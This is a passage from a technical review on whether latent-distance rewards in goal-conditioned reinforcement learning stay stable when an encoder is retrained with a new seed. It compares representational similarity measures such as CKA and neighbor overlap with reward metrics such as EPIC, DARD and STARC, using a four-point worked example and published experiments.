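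For the four points, the Pearson correlation between the six pairs of distances is 0.76, and the Spearman (rank) correlation is 0.61. Both are lower than CKA but still well above −0.5. Three of the six distances don't involve G, and the correlation also compares distances from different starting points, such as G to A with B to C, a comparison that isn't used in a reward for reaching G.

Neighbor overlap is a more local measure. It counts how many of an input's *k* nearest neighbors under one encoder are also among its *k* nearest under the other. Dividing by *k* and averaging over inputs gives a score between 0 and 1, with a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1). With *k* = 2, the four points score 0.875, compared with 0.67 by chance. For G alone the overlap is 0.5, because its nearest neighbors are B and C under the plain encoder and A and B under the stretched one. A perfect score means that both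 encoders place the same *k* states nearest to each goal, but they may still order those states, and all the states farther away, differently.

The table compares the measures on the four points. Its last row is the average over goals of the rank correlation between distance fields.

| Measure | Changes that leave it unaffected | Four-point score | What a perfect score fixes on the tested inputs |
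|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 0.91 | Every goal ranking |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map, shift | 1 | No goal ranking in general |
| Procrustes distance, both sets scaled to unit size | Same as CKA | 0.22 (0 is perfect) | Every goal ranking |
| RSA, Pearson | Same as CKA, plus adding a constant to all distances | 0.76 | Every goal ranking |
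| RSA, Spearman | Anything that preserves the order of all distances | 0.61 | Every goal ranking |
| Neighbor overlap, *k* = 2 | Anything that preserves each input's two nearest neighbors | 0.875 | The two nearest states to each goal, in either order |
| Per-goal rank correlation | Anything that preserves every goal ranking | 0.47 | Every goal ranking |

Shi and colleagues arrange such comparisons by strength. Proportional distances imply the same order of all distances, which implies the same ranking from each input, which implies the same nearest neighbors. The reverse implications do not hold. Two encoders can produce the same order of distances and still have a CKA close to zero if one set of distances is a strongly nonlinear increasing function of the other and the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs.

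A low CKA could therefore be harmless to a goal ranking. Shi and colleagues tested whether bending explained the differences between real models by comparing 136 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. They fitted a straight line relating the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve instead. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy, so almost all of what the straight line missed was disagreement that no order-preserving change could remove. This result may not hold for two seeds of one encoder, because the paired models were of different kinds.

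### A measure for one goal at a time

In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) scored each input separately. Their measure, pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), is the cosine similarity between an input's rows in the two similarity matrices. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Overall CKA was above 0.9, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images had a PNKA below 0.85. The two classifiers disagreed most often on low-scoring images. Images unlike the training data were more likely to score low, so latent distances to an unusual goal image may be less consistent across retrained encoders.

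PNKA is better suited to rewards, but it still uses dot products measured from the average latent rather than distances from the goal. In the four-point example, G has a PNKA score of 0.87, so it would not count as a low-scoring point.

The measure that fits the question compares the two distance fields directly. Choose a goal *g* and a set of *n* other states. Rank the states by distance to *g* under each encoder, and let δ(*s*) be the difference between the two ranks of state *s*. With no ties, the rank correlation is

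ρ(*g*) = 1 − 6 Σ δ(*s*)² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

With G as the goal, the rank differences are 2, −1 and −1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. With the other points as goals, ρ is 0.5 for A, 0.87 for B (where the plain encoder has a tie) and 1 for C. The average over all four goals is 0.47.

This average describes a typical goal, but someone who uses the encoder with one goal image needs to know how low the correlation can be for a single goal. If the ranking is unchanged for 90 of 100 goals and the correlation is −0.5 for the other ten, the average is still 0.85. A report should therefore give the spread over goals alongside the mean, for instance the fifth percentile and the worst goal.

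The spread over encoders needs separate treatment. Ten seeds give 45 pairs, but each encoder appears in nine of them, so one odd training run can lower a fifth of the results. Treating the pairs as 45 independent measurements would understate the uncertainty. One remedy is to resample whole encoders when computing an interval. Shi and colleagues instead put each training run in only one pair. They call agreement reliable when the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the share of agreeing pairs exceeds 0.9. Meeting that threshold takes at least 29 pairs, or 58 training runs, even if every pair agrees.

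The correlation also depends on which states are compared. Rankings over a whole map mostly reflect far-apart states, while a planner that keeps only the nearest candidates depends on how the states closest to the goal are ordered. Reporting the correlation separately for those states would show whether the encoders disagree about them. These measurements take little computation once the encoders are trained. Using every position on the TwoRoom grid as a goal requires about 3.5 million distances per encoder.

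A high per-goal correlation shows only that the encoders agree. An encoder retrained with a second seed could perfectly reproduce the poor TwoRoom ranking that You and colleagues found.

### What the measures find in retrained networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. CKA matched the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 to 15.1 percent for the CCA variants. This showed that CKA can match layers, which is much easier than preserving the order of states around a goal.

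They also claimed that distances between images, which latent-distance rewards rely on, should be similar across networks trained from different starting weights. The networks developed similar high-variance directions, and distances depend mostly on those directions. In the layer before the output, however, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, which is the number of image classes. All the networks had been trained with labels that specified which images belong together. LeWorldModel trains without labels, and SIGReg pushes its latents towards equal variance in all directions, so there is less reason to expect a few shared directions to dominate its distances.

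Duong and colleagues studied encoders much more similar to the one in RIG. They compared 1,800 variational autoencoders trained on pictures of simple shapes, covering six training objectives, six regularization strengths and 50 seeds. Their distance between encoders ignored rotation and compared both the means and the covariances of the encoders' Gaussian outputs. They could often predict an autoencoder's seed from its nearest neighbors under this distance, whereas guessing would succeed one time in 50. Each seed was used with 36 combinations of objective and strength, so its effect on the geometry must have stayed recognizable when both changed. They concluded that the features of such encoders may have limited interpretability on these data. The result shows that the seed affects latent distances, but a small, consistent effect would be enough to predict the seed, so goal rankings could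 change only slightly.

To study how such differences arise, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied an image classifier during training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, but the same change had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training. The final networks' inner representations differed more when the alteration was earlier or larger, as measured by angular CKA, the angle whose cosine is the CKA score. Reordering the neurons to match did not bring the networks back to the same solution. Encoders retrained with the same seed may therefore still differ if the hardware introduces tiny differences in the first steps.

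Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether further training on the same data erases such differences. Pairs of small networks started from identical weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. One network saw the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other saw 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 percent accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. But CKA, averaged over two layers, was only about 0.86, and the networks disagreed on 3 percent of test images. In a longer run with five pairs, CKA was 0.85 after 10,000 shared training steps and 0.81 after 50,000.

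With 500 labeled examples per digit, linear probes on Mutlu's paired networks differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on average. The information was equally available in both networks, but their geometry differed, as with the plain and stretched encoders. The networks in each pair started from the same weights but learned the tasks in different orders, so the experiment measures the effect of training history, which is only one of the things a seed changes.

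The seed can also account for much of the variation in the measures. Notaro and colleagues trained their brain-signal networks with three seeds and attributed 57 to 69 percent of the variance in their representational measures to the seed. The percentages are rough with so few seeds, but a researcher who compares settings using one run of each could easily mistake the seed's effect for the setting's.

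### How the choice of measure changes the conclusion

Shi and colleagues responded to a dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable networks converge on one representation of the world. Its supporters had shown that neighbor overlap between vision and language models grows with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected the scores for chance and found that neighbor overlap still grew with model size, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared.

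The correction caused part of the conflict. The study took the highest score over all pairs of layers and subtracted a chance level, which for CKA rises with the layers' effective dimension. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. With debiased CKA, it changed the correlation by at most 0.06.

Preprocessing had an equally large effect. In another model family, dropping a step that clipped extreme values changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.70 to −1.00. When comparing encoders for a latent-distance reward, the normalization should match the one the reward uses, because distances computed with a different normalization would define a different reward.

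Neighbor overlap can depend on the size of the test set. With *k* fixed, a larger test set brings the nearest neighbors closer, so the measure compares finer detail. Between vision and language models, the median overlap of the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but the overlap hardly changed for four pairs of language models that differed only in seed. Results from test sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if *k* is the same fraction of the test set. Even then, Shi and colleagues found close agreement for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 but not for *k* = 1.

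They also retrained a linear autoencoder, which is simple enough to analyze exactly. Its encoder and decoder are both matrices, so the decoder can undo any invertible stretch of the latents without affecting the loss. They proved that under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the starting weights determine the stretch, and more training data does not remove it. In the experiment, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed within the set tolerances on CKA, scaled distances or neighbor sets, at any finite amount of data. Measured against an encoder that stretches nothing, the largest stretch factor was typically about 2.2 times the smallest, compared with 1.56 in the four-point example.

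Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced this ratio to about 1.02. All three measures then agreed reliably across runs with 4,096 or more training examples. Designers normally add weight decay to help training, not to shape the agent's goal, but here it determined whether the seed affected the distances.

In nonlinear image classifiers, whether retrained encoders were alike depended on the measure. Shi and colleagues compared the nine-number latents that fed each classifier's final linear layer. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both scaled distances and neighbor sets. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbor sets, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. However, the distances between latents varied more from run to run than the distances between the networks' outputs.

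## Measuring how far apart two latent-distance rewards are

The per-goal rank correlation compares only the order of states, which is all that LeWorldModel's planner uses. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, so the size of each reward matters too. Reward-comparison metrics take size into account. They measure the distance between two reward functions and ignore differences that cannot change the best policy.

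A researcher could instead train a policy on each reward and compare what the policies do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give two reasons not to rely on this. Policy training can fail even when the reward is good, and two policies can behave alike even when their rewards differ. Suppose a user ranks three states, and a learned reward puts the favorite first but swaps the other two. The agent looks reliable as long as it can reach the favorite, but if the way there is blocked, it goes to the user's last choice.

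### Differences that cannot change the best policy

The return of a policy is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is the discount factor. Three changes to a reward leave the best policy the same in a task that never ends:

- Adding a constant *k* to every reward raises every policy's return by *k*/(1 − γ).
- Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number.
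- Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Along an endless path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the policy does not control.

A metric that counted these changes would assign large distances to pairs of rewards that lead to the same behavior, such as the rewards −*d* from two encoders that differ only by a uniform scaling.

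The rule about constants may not hold when reaching the goal ends the episode, because a reward of −1 per step then gives the agent a reason to hurry, while +1 per step gives it a reason to delay.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which removes all three differences in two stages.

The first stage, canonicalization, removes shaping and constant shifts. It replaces a reward *R* with

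canon(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *U*, *Y*) − *R*(*s*, *U*, *Y*) − γ*R*(*X*, *U*, *Y*)].

Here *a* is the action, *X* and *Y* are states drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and *U* is an action drawn from another. If a designer has shaped the reward with a potential Φ, increasing Φ(*s*) lowers the first term and raises −E[*R*(*s*, *U*, *Y*)] by the same amount. Increasing Φ(*s*′) raises the first term by γ times the increase and lowers the second term by the same amount. The last term cancels any constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical form.

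The second stage removes scale. It draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions, with weights, on which the comparison takes place. It then computes the Pearson correlation *r* between the two canonical rewards and converts it to a distance:

*D* = √((1 − *r*)/2).

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The square root makes small disagreements look larger than they do in the correlation. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

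EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it obeys the usual rules for a distance except that it can be zero for two different rewards. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the rewards from two seeds are each within 0.1 of a reference reward, they are within 0.2 of each other.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, the return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward. If it follows the best policy for *R*₂ instead of the best policy for *R*₁, its loss as measured by *R*₁ is at most

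16*K* ‖*R*₁‖ *D*/(1 − γ).

‖*R*₁‖ measures the overall size of the reward. *K* is large enough that, at every time step, each policy makes each transition at most *K* times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of the policies makes, no such *K* exists and the bound does not apply.

### The special case of latent distance

EPIC becomes much simpler for a reward that depends only on the next state, such as −*d*. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, give the derivation. With *R*(*s*′) in place of *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), every expectation in the canonical form is over the same random state *Y*:

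canon(*R*)(*s*′) = *R*(*s*′) + γE[*R*(*Y*)] − E[*R*(*Y*)] − γE[*R*(*Y*)] = *R*(*s*′) − E[*R*(*Y*)].

The canonical reward is the original minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. So the EPIC distance between the rewards −*d*₁ and −*d*₂ is √((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between the two distance fields for that goal.

Exact canonicalization is also feasible only in small environments, because it needs the reward of every transition (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). Comparing two latent-distance rewards without it takes only a sample of states and one distance per state from each encoder.

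In the four-point example, the distances to G from G, A, B and C are 0, 3, 2 and 2.83 under the plain encoder and 0, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.97 under the stretched one. The EPIC distance between the two rewards depends heavily on the coverage distribution's weight on G.

| States compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, equally weighted | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| G, A, B and C, equally weighted | 0.94 | 0.17 |
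| Half the weight on G, the rest shared equally | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Nearly all the weight on G | 0.98 | 0.09 |

On A, B and C alone, the rewards are not much closer to each other than unrelated rewards are. Adding the goal image, G, makes them look similar, but this is little evidence that the encoders agree, because every encoder puts the goal image at distance zero from itself.

The relevant row depends on where the agent can go. Suppose it starts at a junction, moves once to any point it can reach, and stays there. If it can reach G, it goes to G under both rewards, so changing the encoder doesn't affect where it ends up. If it can reach only A, B and C, it goes to B under the plain reward and to A under the stretched one. The plain reward ranks A last, so changing the encoder sends the agent to the worst available point, as judged by the plain reward, instead of the best.

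The regret bound is too loose to separate these cases. With equal weight on the four points, *K* is at least 4, because an agent can spend all its time at one point. Subtracting the average from the plain reward reduces ‖*R*₁‖ to 1.19 without affecting regret. Even so, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the EPIC distance is below about 0.04, which requires a correlation above 0.997.

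### Choosing the states to compare

Gleave and colleagues showed why coverage matters with a reward designed so that EPIC could miss its error. In a maze where a point must get around a wall to a goal, their "Mirage" reward matched the true one almost everywhere but was higher near a decoy state than at the goal. The EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, 0.017 on transitions from random actions, and 0.40 on transitions from a mixture that switched between the two. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward.

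They also tested another kind of overly narrow coverage, in which random movement was confined to a small square that did not contain the goal. A reward learned by regression had been within 0.04 of the true reward on the three earlier distributions, but here its distance was 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards. The true reward presumably varied little inside the square, so small errors in the learned reward dominated the correlation. Comparing only A, B and C has a similar effect, because the differences between their distances to G are much smaller than the distances themselves.

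Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. For a latent-distance reward, the evaluator must also choose how much weight to give the goal and its surroundings, and whether to include places the agent rarely visits. The weight matters because expert demonstrations that spend a long time at the goal will make encoders look alike. Rarely visited places matter because an encoder might put an unrelated state there close to the goal. Reporting the distance for several sets of states, as in the table above, is more informative than reporting a single number.

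### Taking the environment into account

EPIC does not depend on how actions move the agent, so a small EPIC distance can support a guarantee for untested environments if the coverage is adequate. For the same reason, EPIC also counts some differences that do not matter in the environment at hand.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) described a related problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. EPIC's canonicalization pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward can return almost any number for these transitions because it saw nothing like them in training. In a task with bouncing balls, policies trained on a reward learned by regression did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward, even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.69.

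Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *U*, *Z*) − *R*(*s*, *U*, *Y*) − γ*R*(*Y*, *U*, *Z*)].

*Y* is now a state reached by taking a random action from *s*, and *Z* is a state reached by taking a random action from *s*′. As in EPIC, the final step is to compute a Pearson distance. DARD gave a distance of 0.03 for the regression reward.

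Latent-distance rewards don't have this problem, because they depend on single states, not transitions between two. DARD still measures something different for them. When the reward depends only on the next state, the two terms with γ cancel and leave *R*(*s*′) − E[*R*(*Y*)]. This is how much closer to the goal a step brings the agent than a random step from the same state would. Two encoders could give very similar rewards for which regions are near the goal and still differ on which small movements help.

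But when steps are short, these differences are tiny, and errors in the reward can be much larger. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is poorly suited to robotics tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as negative distance to the goal.

### STARC and the two-sided bound

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for standardized reward comparison, defines a family of metrics with stronger guarantees for a known environment. Each metric works in three steps.

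1. Canonicalize. This step removes shaping and one further harmless difference. If an action can lead to several next states, moving reward between them without changing the action's expected reward has no effect on any policy's expected return.
2. Normalize. Dividing the canonical reward by its own size removes scale. A reward that is zero everywhere after canonicalization stays as it is.
3. Measure. The metric is the distance between the two normalized rewards, for example the Euclidean distance.

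One way to canonicalize is to fix any policy π, such as random action, and let *V*(*s*) be its expected return from state *s* under the reward in question. The canonical reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is then

E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S*′)],

where *S*′ is the next state. This equals the return gained by taking action *a* now and following π afterwards, instead of following π from the start.

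In the junction example, suppose the fixed policy picks each available point equally often. With Euclidean size and distance, a STARC distance runs from 0 to 2, so we halve it to match EPIC's scale. The halved distance between the plain and stretched rewards is 0.63 if the agent can reach only A, B and C, and 0.17 if it can also reach G. These are the first two values in the table above, but here the available moves determine which one applies, so we don't have to choose a coverage distribution.

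Skalse and colleagues call a metric *D* sound if there is a constant *U* such that, whenever *R*₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

*J*₁(π₁) − *J*₁(π₂) ≤ *U* · (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) · *D*(*R*₁, *R*₂).

*J*₁ is a policy's expected return under *R*₁, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. In a sound metric, a small distance guarantees that no change of policy that looks acceptable under *R*₂ loses much of the available return under *R*₁. A metric is complete if there is also a positive constant *L* such that some pair of policies loses at least *L* · (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) · *D*(*R*₁, *R*₂), so a large distance guarantees that a harmful change exists. (Completeness also requires zero distance between two rewards that are both indifferent among all policies.)

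Every STARC metric is sound and complete. Its distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order, and any other metric with both properties agrees with it up to constant factors.

EPIC has neither property. Its upper bound on regret is relative to ‖*R*₁‖, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return, so a loss that is small relative to ‖*R*₁‖ may still be most of the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. It also has no lower bound, because two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still order all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return and regret is always zero. STARC can have a lower bound because it applies to one environment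 at a time.

These guarantees assume finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues also estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. Their reference reward was based on the distance to a target, with a penalty for large actions. A shaped copy of it should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These rewards were ranked in the right order, but an error of 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 2 could easily hide the difference between two seeds. For the reward −*d*, the plain correlation is less exact in theory but much easier to estimate.

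### Rewarding progress

The reward for progress, *d*(*s*) − *d*(*s*′), depends on two states, so the short formula doesn't apply directly. Writing *m* for the average distance E[*d*(*Y*)], canonicalization gives

*d*(*s*) − *d*(*s*′) + γ(*d*(*s*′) − *m*) − (*d*(*s*) − *m*) − γ(*m* − *m*) = (1 − γ)(*m* − *d*(*s*′)).

When γ is below 1, the canonical form of the progress reward is 1 − γ times the canonical form of −*d*. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so two encoders are as far apart under the progress reward as under −*d*.

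When γ is 1, the progress reward is pure shaping, with Φ = −*d*, so the canonical reward is zero everywhere and the correlation is undefined. A program that computes it anyway will either fail or return a number made of rounding errors. The encoder still has an influence, because in an episode of fixed length the agent gains by finishing closer to the goal. Shaping doesn't change the optimal policy in an endless, discounted task because the potential of later states is discounted towards zero, but here the potential of the last state is included in the return without any discount. The simple remedy is to compare the distance fields themselves.

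Adding progress to another reward can leave the EPIC distance near zero. Gleave and colleagues tested a point moving along a line, with a reward of 1 within 0.05 of the origin. They compared this with the same reward plus a shaping term based on distance from the origin. The EPIC distance between the two was below 0.001. Under another metric, which correlates episode returns, the distance was 0.56 because the shaping term depended on where each episode started.

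### Squaring the distance

The rewards −*d* and −*d*² rank all states identically, but the EPIC distance between them is not zero. For the plain encoder and all four points, the correlation between *d* and *d*² is 0.97, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.11. By this measure, squaring the plain encoder's distances changes the reward about two-thirds as much as switching to the stretched encoder does.

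The difference between −*d* and −*d*² matters when the agent has to weigh distances against each other. This happens when outcomes are random, as in the earlier example of a certain and an uncertain distance, or when rewards accumulate over several steps. For example, without discounting, two steps at distances 1 and 3 give the same total reward under −*d* as two steps at distance 2, namely −4. Under −*d*², the first pair gives −10 and the second gives −8.

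When only the order of the final states matters, as in LeWorldModel's planner, the EPIC distance overstates the change, and rank correlation is the better measure.

Squaring the latent distance also changes how far apart the rewards from two encoders are. With all four points equally weighted, the plain and stretched rewards are 0.17 apart under −*d* and 0.29 apart under −*d*². A reported distance between rewards is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the form of the reward, and distances from studies that used different forms are not directly comparable.

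### An early application to CLIP

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used the next-state formula to evaluate rewards from CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar latents. The goal was a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward was the cosine similarity between the latents of the sentence and the current image.

They compared this reward with human labels, which were 1 for goal states and 0 for all others. For a 0/1 reward, the correlation simplifies to

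*r* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) · (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/σ,

where *p* is the share of goal states, *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the average CLIP rewards of goal and non-goal states, and σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward. The EPIC distance is small when the reward separates the two groups clearly.

The kneeling experiment tested four CLIP models, from small to large. A person judged how often the trained agent knelt, and an attempt counted as a success if the agent knelt for at least half the time steps.

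| CLIP model | Success rate | EPIC distance to human labels |
|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% | Largest |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% | Falling steadily with model size |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% | Falling steadily with model size |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% | Smallest |

Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the distances without listing their values, and described the trend as close to linear in the logarithm of model size. The success rate, however, jumped from 0 to 100 percent between the two largest models. The distances could be used to identify the better rewards, but not to tell at what point the agent would start to succeed.

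Two features of the experiment limit its relevance to retraining. The labeled images came from agents trained with the largest model, so they might not include any strange poses that an agent trained with a smaller model would find and that model's reward would rate highly. A similar gap in coverage hid Mirage. The experiment also compared different models with human labels, not retrained copies of one model with each other.

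Comparing a reward with 0/1 labels ignores how it orders the non-goal states. In the four-point example, suppose the label is 1 for G and 0 for A, B and C. The plain reward is then 0.16 from the label, and the stretched reward is 0.09 from it. The stretched encoder scores better because its non-goal states lie at more similar distances from G, although the state nearest to G is not the same as in the plain encoder.

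### Do the metrics predict what agents achieve?

Rewards at a large EPIC distance from the true reward have generally led to low returns. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, with coverage from the mixture of policies, two learned rewards at distances of 0.03 and 0.06 from the true reward led to returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from the true reward. Two others, at 0.40 and 0.89, led to returns of about −27 and −31. The pattern held after the researchers moved the wall, although they had computed the distances in the original maze.

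Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, used EPIC to choose among many skills an agent had already learned, each with its own learned reward. For a new task, they chose the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance to the task's reward, without trying any skill in the environment. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the chosen skill scored about 96, compared with 17 for a random skill and 85 for the best of ten skills tried in the environment. In a separate test, matching rewards by EPIC scored 21, while matching them by their raw differences scored 9 or less.

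Skalse and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding STARC metric. How size and distance were measured could matter more than the choice among the three metrics. Keeping EPIC's canonicalization but measuring both by the largest single entry reduced the correlation to 0.052.

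Small distances have been much less informative. In Wulfe and colleagues' robot-arm task, with transitions from random actions, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one learned by regression (0.165 versus 0.182). Yet policies trained on the preference reward earned 33 on average, while those trained on the regression reward earned 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but their distances (0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for regression) differed little given how much better the regression policies did.

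*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards that language models wrote as code. Their EPIC distance from the reference reward supplied with each task was 0.2 to 0.45, compared with about 0.7 for random rewards. Within that range, the distance hardly predicted how well the trained agents did. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on another.

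Several things could explain this. The comparison used transitions from a competent policy, which may not cover the states where a flawed reward leads an agent to the wrong behavior. The benchmark scores often measured something other than the reference reward, such as whether the arm completed its task. EPIC also removes shaping, which can determine whether an agent finds a good policy within its training budget.

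Gleave and colleagues also suggest using these metrics to group learned rewards by their distances from each other when no true reward is available. Rewards in a large group are more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar rewards. This argument is weaker for encoders that differ only in seed, because they share their data and training objective and so can share the same errors.

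## What changes when only the training seed changes

Experiments that retrain an encoder with a new seed have measured the distances between fixed pairs of inputs, the encoder's agreement with true distance, or the success of an agent that uses the encoder. These are all indirect measures of how much the reward changes, because distances can change without changing a goal ranking, and agents can be equally successful with different rewards.

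### Distances between fixed pairs

Syrota and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They trained 30 generative models with different initial seeds on each of two image datasets. In every model, they measured the latent distance between the two images in each of 100 random test pairs. For each pair, they then computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 30 distances divided by their mean. A coefficient of 0.1 means that the distance typically deviates from its mean by about 10 percent.

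The first dataset contained three classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. The model had two-dimensional latents and a decoder guaranteed never to map two latents to the same picture. The second dataset was CelebA, a collection of face photographs. For this one, the model was an ordinary variational autoencoder, the kind RIG uses, with 64-dimensional latents and a decoder without that guarantee.

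In each model they measured the Euclidean distance, which most latent-distance rewards use, and the geodesic distance. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path along the surface formed by all the pictures the decoder can produce. To find it, they drew a curve between two latents, decoded the points along it, and adjusted the curve to minimize the total change in the picture along the way.

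On both datasets, Euclidean distances varied more from seed to seed than geodesic distances. The geodesic coefficients had a lower mean and a narrower spread, with *t*-statistics for the difference of −8.64 on MNIST and −22.33 on CelebA. The paper reports *p*-values of 1.00 because its null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, which is the result Syrota and colleagues expected. The *t*-statistics probably overstate the certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and so are not independent.

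The theorem behind the experiment concerns two models, a and b, that have learned exactly the same distribution of pictures. Their decoders, *f*_a and *f*_b, must be smooth, must not flatten any direction or map two latents to one picture, and must produce the same surface of pictures. The function

*A*(*z*) = *f*_b⁻¹(*f*_a(*z*))

then takes each latent in model a to the latent in model b that decodes to the same picture. A path between two latents in model a decodes to the same series of pictures as the matching path in model b, so both paths have the same decoded length. The shortest path must therefore have the same length in both models.

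Euclidean latent distance is like distance measured with a ruler on a map of the Earth. The ruler gives different results for the same two cities on different map projections, although the distance along the ground is the same. Syrota and colleagues prove that Euclidean latent distance can be the same in every equally good model only if the surface of pictures has zero curvature, like a sheet of paper that has been bent but not stretched.

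For Euclidean distances, the coefficient of variation includes changes in the overall scale of the latent space, which don't affect how goals are ranked. Geodesic distances are measured in the units of the images, so this scaling doesn't affect them. Scaling could therefore explain some of the gap between the two coefficients.

An older experiment removed that ambiguity. In *What is a meaningful representation of protein sequences?* (2020; revised version in *Nature Communications*, 2022), Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma trained a variational autoencoder with two latent dimensions on one protein family, using five seeds. They measured distances between the same pairs of proteins in each model and divided every distance by that model's mean distance, which cancels uniform scaling. The standard deviation across models still averaged 0.23 for Euclidean distances, compared with 0.11 for geodesic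 distances.

Neither experiment measured rankings, but a rough calculation shows how often such a spread could change them. Suppose two states lie, on average, at 1.0 and 1.2 times the mean distance from the goal, and their distances vary independently across seeds with normal distributions. Two retrained encoders would then put the states in opposite orders about 39 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.23, and about 18 percent of the time if it is 0.11. Swaps would be rarer if a new seed tended to lengthen or shorten both distances together.

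Some parts of a ranking may be more stable than others. When Syrota and colleagues retrained a model of gene activity in cells, the clusters of cells were similar each time, but the distances between clusters changed considerably. If a latent-distance reward behaved the same way, the states most like the goal would stay near it, but groups of more distant states would change places in the ranking. Moschella and colleagues had earlier found Euclidean latent distances robust enough to be useful in practice. The two findings are compatible if an application can tolerate such changes.

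### Agreement with true distance

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) checked retrained encoders against true distances in a U-shaped maze. Their baseline, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), trains its encoders to identify which goals the agent went on to reach. Their method, direction-conditioned policies (DCP), also gives the policy the direction and distance to its target in latent space. The encoders receive coordinates, not images.

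They trained five encoders per method and compared latent distances with the lengths of the shortest routes around the walls for 100,128 pairs of positions. For 2,336 pairs where heading straight for the goal is the wrong first move, they also checked whether the direction in which latent distance falls fastest matches the start of a shortest route. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five encoders.

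| Measure | CRL | DCP |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with route length | 0.471 ± 0.031 | 0.756 ± 0.041 |
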